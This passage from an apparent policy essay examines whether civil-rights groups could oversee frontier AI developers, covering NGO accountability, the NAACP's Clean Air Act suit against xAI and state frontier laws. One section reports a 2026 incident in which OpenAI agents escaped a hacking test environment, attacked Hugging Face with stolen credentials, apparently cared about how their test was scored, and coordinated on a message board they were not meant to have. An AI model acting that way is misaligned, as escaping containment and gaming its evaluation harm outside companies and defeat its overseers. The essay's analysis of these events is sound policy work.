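The same problem would arise on a larger scale if a national group oversaw a frontier developer. Grant and Keohane observe that few nongovernmental organizations have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and members. They cite Greenpeace's 1995 campaign to stop Shell from disposing of an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation contained 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell estimated. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace had to admit that its figure was much too high. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figures.

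An overseer could make the same mistake by accusing a developer of bias on the strength of a badly designed audit. It could also do the opposite and approve a model that turns out to discriminate. What happens next depends on who has power over the group:

| Who | What they can do | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Vote out leaders, change policy, resign | People the group speaks for who never joined |
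| The board | Fire the director, change priorities | Everyone, if the board picks its own successors |
| Clients | Dismiss the lawyer, complain to the bar, sue for malpractice | Others whom the case affects, though a judge reviews class settlements |
| Funders | Stop paying | People whose priorities differ from the funders' |

NAACP members can correct their leaders through resolutions, which local branches propose, delegates vote on at the national convention, and the board ratifies. In one resolution, the NAACP demands community benefits agreements for data centers, so that policy did not come only from its staff.

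Members have also used their power against the leadership. In 1994 the NAACP's board fired the executive director, Benjamin Chavis, who, without telling the board, had promised up to $332,400 of the organization's money to settle a former employee's claim. The following February, members passed a vote of no confidence in the chairman, William Gibson, and the board replaced him with Myrlie Evers-Williams by one vote. But the national organization also has power over its local leaders, and it suspended those of the Atlanta branch.

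The Distributed AI Research Institute has no comparable members. It opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. A community that felt misrepresented by the institute could not replace its director, but it could stop cooperating and complain publicly, which would hurt the institute because its reputation depends on such partnerships.

Funders can sanction an organization faster than anyone else, and they may do so for the wrong reasons. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google, parted with a team of antitrust researchers after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google had anything to do with it. Membership organizations also take corporate money and partners. For example, the NAACP produced a white paper on AI in health care with the drug company Sanofi (NAACP,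 *Building a Healthier Future*, 2026). The partnership does not show that Sanofi influenced the NAACP's views, but a similar partnership with OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with a seat overseeing OpenAI.

These groups have a reasonable defense. Grant and Keohane think weak accountability matters less for organizations with little power, and a group that can only publish reports loses its audience if it raises too many false alarms. But they add that the problem becomes more serious as such organizations gain power. A group that could sue a developer and read its confidential files would have much more power than Greenpeace did.

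Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat. This would create a real sanction, but the state would probably choose the winner, and a group that wants to keep its seat may start pleasing the agency instead of the people it represents. Grant and Keohane describe this conflict at the World Bank, which speaks of empowering poor people but answers mainly to the governments that fund it. A law could reduce the conflict by requiring the overseer to make its funding public, report regularly to its constituents and face some kind of vote by them before its term is renewed.

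### Participation without power

Some researchers object that even well-run participation can leave the company in full control. Their argument goes back at least to Sherry Arnstein, a planner who in 1969 ranked kinds of citizen participation on a ladder. She classed consultation as tokenism because officials could listen to residents and then ignore them.

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training data, or who solve image puzzles to prove they are human, already participate by working, often without pay or credit. Consultation brings people in briefly to comment on a design. Participation as justice means a long-term relationship in which people share power. Sloane and her colleagues warned of "participation-washing,"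 in which a company uses one of the weaker kinds to make a product look legitimate.

The Facebook audit could be criticized as mostly consultation, because civil-rights groups helped choose the topics but the company made the decisions. The NAACP's proposals for health AI are open to the same criticism. The NAACP asks for patient advisory groups and wants communities to "influence how AI is developed," but it does not ask for patients to be able to stop a hospital from using a tool.

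In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues were more hopeful, but they too warned that companies can co-opt participation. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected hundreds of hours of recordings from its community to build speech-recognition tools. It kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to outside technology companies. The community had bargaining power because it owned something the companies lacked. People whose writing a frontier developer has already collected from the internet don't have that bargaining power.

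Frontier models make participation harder, a problem Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng and colleagues examined in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024). A foundation model is a general model that other companies adapt for many uses. Patients can say useful things about software that schedules their operations, but it is much harder for them to comment on a model that might schedule operations, write advertisements or grade essays. It is also unclear whom to invite. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys gasoline could demand one in the oil cartel OPEC. Nearly everyone could make a similar claim on OpenAI.

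Suresh and colleagues propose a "subfloor," a layer between the general model and the products built on it. It would hold shared data, technical tools and rules for one field, such as clinical care, journalism or financial services. Nurses and patients might decide, for example, how any medical product built on the model should handle a patient's dialect. This is a sensible place for civil-rights groups to take part, because the people affected are easier to identify and the rules would cover many products at once. But the developer would still control the model, and an update could undo the groups' work, so the subfloor would need a contract or law to protect it.

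In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on suggested rules and add their own. Anthropic trained one small model on the results and another on rules its staff had written. The two were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This is good evidence that public input can shape a general model without making it less useful.

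The experiment did not amount to accountability, because Anthropic chose the process and could ignore the answers. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The participants were also meant to resemble the American public, so people whom AI had harmed had no extra say. A developer could repeat the exercise with people who speak African American English or use disability services, and commit beforehand to adopt their rules or explain publicly why it would not. Participants would still have less power than Sloane and colleagues want, but they could hold the company to its promise.

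## The power to sue a frontier developer

A developer that breaks a promise or a law may face no consequences unless someone can take it to court. The third power in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism was the right to sue on the same footing as the regulator. Some American statutes already grant a similar right, including the federal Clean Air Act, which the NAACP is using against xAI.

### How a citizen suit works

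In a citizen suit, a private person or organization enforces a public law against whoever is breaking it. Under the Clean Air Act the process has four steps:

1. The plaintiff sends a notice of the violation to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).
2. The plaintiff waits 60 days. If the EPA or the state takes the company to court first and pursues the case diligently, the citizen suit can't go ahead. A plaintiff who claims that someone built a major source of pollution without the required permit can skip the wait.
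3. The plaintiff sues in federal court, and the EPA may join the case.
4. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to comply, fine it up to $124,426 for each day of violation, and make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

Nearly all of any fine goes to the U.S. Treasury, so an organization can't make money from these suits, but it may recover what it spent on lawyers.

### Who has standing

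The statute allows "any person" to sue, but the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. The plaintiff must have standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. An organization can rely on an injury of its own or on an injury to its members. The second route is associational standing, and its test comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had barred sellers from printing Washington State's apple grades on their crates, and a Washington agency that promoted apples sued on behalf of the growers. The Supreme Court said an organization may sue for its members if:

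- at least one member could have sued alone;
- the interests at stake are germane to the organization's purpose; and
- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

The NAACP's case against xAI fits this test well. Some of its members live near the turbines, its work includes environmental justice, and an order to stop the pollution would help those members without the judge having to assess what each one lost. If the NAACP had sought compensation for members' asthma, it would probably have failed the third part, because the court would have needed separate proof of each member's illness.

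A research institute such as AI Now usually fails the first part because it has no members. Its scholars may know more than anyone else about the pollution from a developer's power plants, but that expertise is not an injury. In the apple case, the Washington agency had no members in the ordinary sense either, but growers and dealers elected its commissioners and paid for its work, and the Court thought that was close enough. An institute whose board was elected and funded by the people it speaks for could make the same argument. Few institutes work that way, so most can only help someone else's case, for instance as expert witnesses.

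### The NAACP's case against xAI

xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, which powers Grok, gets electricity from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 an xAI executive told the state's environmental regulator that the company planned to install turbines there and believed it needed no permit. Four days later the regulator agreed, provided that each turbine stayed on a flatbed trailer and left within twelve months.

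The NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sent their notice on February 13, 2026. Neither the EPA nor the state sued, so the two organizations filed suit 60 days later, on April 14. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. It estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which form smog, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. A plant needs a federal construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides.

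These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and nobody has measured its actual emissions. The plaintiffs compare the 27 turbines, which have a capacity of 495 megawatts, with a different gas plant on the same site for which the state has given MZX Tech a permit. That plant has a capacity of 1,200 megawatts and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the plaintiffs' estimate is right, the turbines could emit about ten times as much per megawatt as the permitted plant, mainly because the larger turbines lack the equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

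The plaintiffs described several of their members to establish standing. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple who live five and a half miles away use their garden less and have talked about moving, partly because one of them has been in the hospital with breathing problems. None claims that the turbines have already made them ill, and they probably don't need to. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that people who stopped using a river because they reasonably feared pollution had suffered an injury.

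On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. Its lawyers said xAI had responded to the notice by adding turbines. There were 57 by June, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the request when she issued her last major decision, on October 30.

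### The Justice Department's intervention

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because Grok supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used a government version of Grok in recent attacks on Iran. xAI later told an appeals court that American forces rely on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict.

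The department also claimed that it alone could decide whether suits like this one continue. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, and the department reasoned that a private group should not be able to enforce it over the president's objection. It added that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided that none was required.

On September 18, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, treating the lack of a ruling from the judge as a refusal. The appeals court declined to pause the case because the judge had not ruled yet. The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026) gives the dates.

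On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would let it end a citizen suit by itself, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the two legal organizations representing the NAACP. Brown also wrote that she did not consider the national-security concerns "relevant", Truthout reported. Her ruling was about who may stop the lawsuit. The government could still raise national security when she decides whether to shut down the turbines, because judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction.

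On October 23 the government filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

### The ruling of October 30

xAI had its own motion to dismiss, which Brown denied a week later in a 28-page opinion. She rejected four arguments, as The Vanguard USA reported:

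- **Standing.** xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and had not shown a direct injury. The statute lets people sue on their "own behalf", which gives the first half of this argument some basis in the text. Brown held that the Clean Air Act does allow the plaintiffs to sue.
- **"Mobile" turbines.** Mississippi exempts mobile sources of pollution, such as trucks, from its permit rules. xAI said its turbines qualified because they sat on trailers, and the state regulator had accepted this. Brown held that they are not mobile sources under the state's plan, which the EPA has approved and which is therefore enforceable in federal court.
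- **Article II.** Brown reasoned that the plaintiffs sue for themselves, in their own name, and for penalties that redress harm to them, so they are not using the president's power.
- **Private delegation.** Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to private parties. Brown found no violation. If citizen plaintiffs are not using government power at all, Congress had none to hand over.

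Her reasoning about Article II is the most open to challenge, because the fines go to the Treasury, which makes them look like public enforcement. In *Laidlaw*, Justice Anthony Kennedy called the Article II question difficult and left it for a later case, and the Supreme Court has not settled it since. The usual reply is that a fine deters future violations, which protects the neighbors no matter who receives the money.

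At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Brown has therefore removed xAI's main legal defense, but she has not found that xAI broke the law or that the plant emits as much as the NAACP estimates.

### Since the rulings

The site kept growing during the lawsuit. By October it had 69 turbines, and the state regulator had given the company a five-month extension, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The plaintiffs now estimate that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, but that this could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. If so,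 the extension will run out well before the new plant is ready.

Removing the turbines would leave an injunction with little effect, but it would not necessarily end the case, because the court could still impose fines for past violations. A thermal camera showed at least nine turbines running on October 31, 2025, 165 days before the complaint. The maximum fine for that period is about $20.5 million for each violation. SpaceX could easily pay that, so the injunction matters more to the company than the fine does.

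*Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that on November 30 the government asked Brown for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case. It needs permission because appeals normally wait until a case is over. The law firm Arnold & Porter had expected an appeal, and wrote in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) that the two rulings could have substantial implications for data-center litigation. Other companies are making the same argument. *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in November the developers of two data centers in San Antonio told a Texas federal court that environmental groups suing them under the Clean Air Act were intruding on executive power.

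Texas is also in the Fifth Circuit, where some judges have already voiced doubts about citizen suits, so one decision could settle both cases. A win for the government would affect much more than air pollution suits. Congress could still let outside groups sue under a frontier AI law, but the president could end any suit he disliked, at least in the circuit's three states.

### Testers and fair-housing groups

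Civil-rights groups had another way to sue long before AI. Fair-housing organizations send pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same apartment, much as an auditor sends a model matched résumés. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company near Richmond, Virginia, had repeatedly told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no apartments available, while telling a white tester that it did. Coleman did not intend to rent, but the Supreme Court let her sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester could not sue on that ground because he had been told the truth.

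The Court also let the organization that sent them sue for its own injury. The organization ran a counseling service for people looking for homes and said the company's lies had made that work harder. Many advocacy groups took this to mean that they could sue whenever they had to spend money responding to something illegal.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge by anti-abortion doctors and medical associations to the rules for an abortion drug. The associations cited their spending on studies and public education to show standing. The Court held unanimously that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" and described *Havens* as an unusual case. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing only for himself, also doubted associational standing.

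The 2024 decision hurts research institutes most. An institute that spends a million dollars studying bias in a language model can't sue the developer over that expense. A group that helps Black workers find jobs has a better chance if a biased tool directly disrupts its placements. Organizations may still be able to use testers in hiring cases, since a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 2000 that people who apply for jobs only to test an employer can sue under Title VII. Most audits of language models use made-up applicants, who can help show that a model is biased but can't be plaintiffs. Real testers would normally have a claim against the employer or the vendor, and would have to trace the rejection to the underlying model before they could sue its developer.

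### The Facebook settlements

Fair-housing groups have already used testing against a company that later became a frontier developer. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and several of its local member groups sued Facebook. They had prepared housing ads for an invented real-estate company, and Facebook's tools let them hide the ads from groups such as families with children. The ACLU and a labor union brought complaints about job ads at around the same time. Facebook argued that federal law protected it from liability for what advertisers did, but the case settled before a court ruled.

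Under the March 2019 settlement, Facebook removed the options to target by age, gender and zip code, paid just under $5 million, sent housing, job and credit ads through a separate system, and created a page where anyone could search the housing ads. It also agreed to let the Alliance test its advertising system to check that the changes worked. By suing, the Alliance won a recognized role in checking a large technology company, which civil-rights groups have rarely done.

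The settlement covered the choices advertisers made, but not the software Facebook used to decide who saw each ad. Miranda Bogen had helped to study this delivery system. The Department of Housing and Urban Development challenged it the same month, when it charged Facebook with discrimination, and the case led to the Justice Department's 2022 settlement. Meta had to replace the delivery system and give up a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers.

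The private groups got results within about a year. The government took more than three years but got changes to the algorithm itself. Now that the government has abandoned disparate impact, fair-housing groups that brought such a case would probably have to find the evidence about the algorithm themselves.

### Who may enforce the state frontier laws

No outside group has a comparable right under the state laws written for frontier developers:

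| Law | Who may sue over a violation |
|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | The government, or any person with standing |
| Fair Housing Act | The government, or anyone whom the discrimination injured |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Apparently also the attorney general |

The only private parties who can sue under SB 53 are certain employees who work on safety, if the developer punishes them for reporting a danger. A civil-rights group could support such an employee but could not bring the case itself.

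If only the attorney general can sue, a violation goes unpunished whenever the attorney general agrees with the company, lacks the staff or has other priorities. All three states elect their attorneys general, so voters have some control, but courts almost never order a prosecutor to bring a case. In the xAI dispute, the state regulator accepted the company's view of the law, the EPA did not sue, and the Justice Department took the company's side. Under a law like SB 53, the dispute would have ended there. But the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, so a judge reviewed the regulator's interpretation and rejected it.

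There are good reasons to limit private suits, however. If any advocacy group could sue a developer for departing from the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the developer would have a strong incentive to keep the framework vague, and the public would learn less. Competitors might also fund lawsuits to slow one another down. The Clean Air Act reduces some of these problems by giving the company 60 days' notice, letting the government take over the case, and sending the fines to the Treasury. A state could copy those limits and let outside groups seek only an order to publish or correct a document.

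Until a state does that, the groups can act indirectly by sending evidence to the attorney general or suing under other laws, as the NAACP did. In California they might try the unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break another law. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice, a test that is easier to meet than the federal one. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a suit over SB 53, and a group that won could get a court order requiring compliance but could not collect the fine.

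State courts also avoid the constitutional limits that threaten citizen suits in the Fifth Circuit, because those limits concern federal courts and the president's power over federal law. A state legislature would face neither obstacle if it let civil-rights groups help enforce its own frontier law in its own courts.

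## Would groups focused on present harms leave catastrophic risks unexamined?

A group with the right to sue under a frontier law could act only on the violations it noticed. Civil-rights and AI ethics groups have spent years looking for discrimination, so they might find a biased model and miss one that could help someone make a pathogen. The worry rests on four claims:

1. Overseers examine what they care about.
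2. These groups care mainly about present harms.
3. Some of them doubt that catastrophic risks are real.
4. Nobody else would look for those risks.

A group can neglect a danger it believes in, so the argument does not depend on the claim that these groups doubt catastrophic risks. But doubt would make the neglect harder to correct, because a skeptical overseer would not think it had missed anything.

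### What sets an overseer's agenda

When civil-rights groups supplied most of the agenda for Facebook's audit, the auditors spent their time on voter suppression, hate speech and advertising, which were those groups' concerns. Strolovitch's survey of advocacy organizations suggests that groups can neglect problems even within their own mission, let alone outside it.

But a law can set what an overseer examines. Auditors under New York City's law calculate impact ratios by race and sex but not by age or disability, because the law requires only the first two. A frontier AI law could likewise require an overseer to check for biological risk even if the overseer had little interest in it, though the law couldn't ensure that the overseer did the checks well.

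Caring about a risk does not guarantee that anyone studies it. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva, with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, nearly three-quarters were about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave, and only 28 were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deceptive models, or keeping control of a model that can't be trusted.

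The count of 28 understates the work on catastrophe. Each paper was counted under one main topic, but a study of how to break a chatbot's safeguards may also bear on biological weapons. Companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests outside conferences. Still, even researchers who worry about catastrophe mostly work on problems only indirectly related to it.

### The case for doubt

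In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied three days later. In 2021 they had written a well-known paper, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots," on the dangers of large language models.

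In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype." They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought it drew attention to "imagined 'powerful digital minds'" and away from exploited workers, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology.

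In their statement, the four also objected to how the letter described AI. People who think of a program as a mind may blame it for what it does, but the four wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants under digital surveillance. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, put the complaint about priorities more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

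Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of DAIR have kept to this position. In May 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI's existential threat (Bender and Hanna, 2026). In September, after weeks of news about rogue agents, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published a reading list for anxious readers, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They wrote that policymakers who worried about an AI apocalypse were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech." Quoting Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, they described "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of one coin, since both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. The description of a November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), criticizes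 top Democrats for growing closer to the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters."

These are the views of a few prominent people, and one of them works at an institute that might ask for a seat. Most of the civil-rights groups have written mainly about other things and have not argued that catastrophic risks are imaginary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 9, 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models began to escape from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and by July 11 they were attacking Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and carried out tens of thousands of actions, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). They also reached a customer's account at Modal Labs, and OpenAI didn't notice for a week, according to Public Citizen's *An Open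 Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but in August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* that they seemed more interested in how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

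### Have events overtaken the skeptics?

Many people thought so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that people should now take loss of control seriously, because the agents had done real damage that nobody intended, without human direction. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, added that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies too. It quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover."

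Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answered three arguments that its columnist, Casey Newton, had met online:

- **The attack was a marketing stunt.** Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners without the company noticing for days, and that law enforcement had become involved. Any benefit from looking powerful could hardly outweigh that.
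- **Agents have no intentions, so there is nothing to fear.** Newton agreed that people build these systems and are responsible for them. But a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them.
- **The models were copying hacker stories in their training data.** If so, Newton wrote, that should worry people more, because the data is full of such stories.

Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers have reason for caution, but the replies stand up well even for readers who don't trust him. The 2023 statement claimed that powerful digital minds are imaginary and concluded that the risks are hypothetical. The break-in showed that this conclusion does not follow, because a program needs no mind to break into a company's servers. People who think language models have no understanding can consistently worry about what the models might do next.

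The break-in doesn't show that extinction is likely, though. Cotra's estimate is a personal judgment about how one event compares with a much larger one that has never happened. The agents' hacking also provides no evidence about whether a model can help someone make a weapon from a virus.

Some skeptics concede that the attack was real but object to how people talk about it. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's message amounted to "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink," something that lets people pass blame along until nobody has it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle," with the press believing people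 from the industry and setting critics aside.

That objection would make an overseer more demanding in some ways. Someone who blames the builders would ask why OpenAI's test environment leaked and why nobody was watching it. But those questions come after the leak, and in early July an overseer who thought that models only imitate text would have had little reason to ask whether the environment could hold them. The disclosures about training data and model design that the 2023 statement called for would not have answered that question, because answering it required testing what the agents could do.

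### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The skeptics make the reverse argument, that attention to catastrophe takes talent, money and political time away from people whom AI is already hurting. Both arguments depend on the supply of attention being fixed, so evidence about one helps in judging the other.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for missing steps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument starts from effects that people attribute to this talk, such as more investment in AI and more influence for tech executives. For each effect, the researchers asked whether the talk had caused it and whether the effect drew attention from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment, for example, is that ChatGPT made investors excited about generative AI.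 The researchers allowed that some distraction is possible when people talk only about systems that don't exist yet and play down the harms of those that do. Executives could also distract from present harms by using future dangers to argue for self-regulation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested a version of the claim on 10,800 people. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in tone from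 affecting the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms (capability), how likely the harms were in the next ten years (likelihood), and how serious they would be if they happened (impact). If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. The effects were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
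|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Some would look significant by chance, so the table counts a result as significant only if it survived a correction for multiple testing. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which did not appear in the third and largest experiment. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but in every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

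This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that Hoes checked the claim that existential risk distracts and it "simply is not true." But participants rated each harm separately and could raise every rating at once, whereas a senator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The Hoes article also concentrates on existential headlines, so it offers little evidence on whether news of present harms makes people forget catastrophe, which is the relevant question for civil-rights groups.

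Silva's count of conference papers, a rough guide to what happened in one institution, shows safety papers growing from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. Ethics kept a fairly steady share of all papers, between 5% and 7%, so safety research did not push it out. But at the general machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. These figures can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had not taken off.

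Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to keep the public engaged, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, groups that talk about present harms could win public support for oversight that also covers catastrophic risks. However, they wrote before the events of 2026, and those events may have changed what messages people respond to.

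### Two research communities

Civil-rights groups often get their technical skill from academics, as the ACLU did when its staff studied New York's hiring audits with university researchers. If those academics seldom work with people who study catastrophic risks, the groups would have little access to expertise on those risks.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for keywords from each field, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then built a network of the authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper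 together.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.5%, so a small number of people account for much of the collaboration between the fields. They also paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and found that a chain of at most five collaborations connected only 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

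The divide is real but less stark than the 83.1% makes it seem. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had matched keywords from both fields. A keyword is weak evidence that someone works in a field, but two communities are hardly isolated if half their members might belong to both. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers. Researchers may also read and cite work by people they never write with.

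Experts are less divided in their concerns than in their collaborations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years from a list of 24 kinds. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). These leading risks include both catastrophic and social harms.

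### Three letters from the summer of 2026

Public letters offer a better test of what the groups themselves care about. Three coalitions wrote to the federal government about AI within eight weeks of one another:

| | July 16 | July 31 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by | Leadership Conference | Public Citizen | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Sent to | House Democrats' AI commission | Congress | President Trump |
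| Organizations | 30 | About 40, plus ten individuals | 28 |
| Main demands | Bias audits, disparate impact liability, privacy, help for workers, no federal override of state laws | An investigation of the break-in; a review of whether frontier developers need stricter laws and independent oversight | Publication of the federal framework for testing frontier models |
| Catastrophic-capability risks | Not mentioned | Cyberattacks and loss of control | Only through the testing framework |

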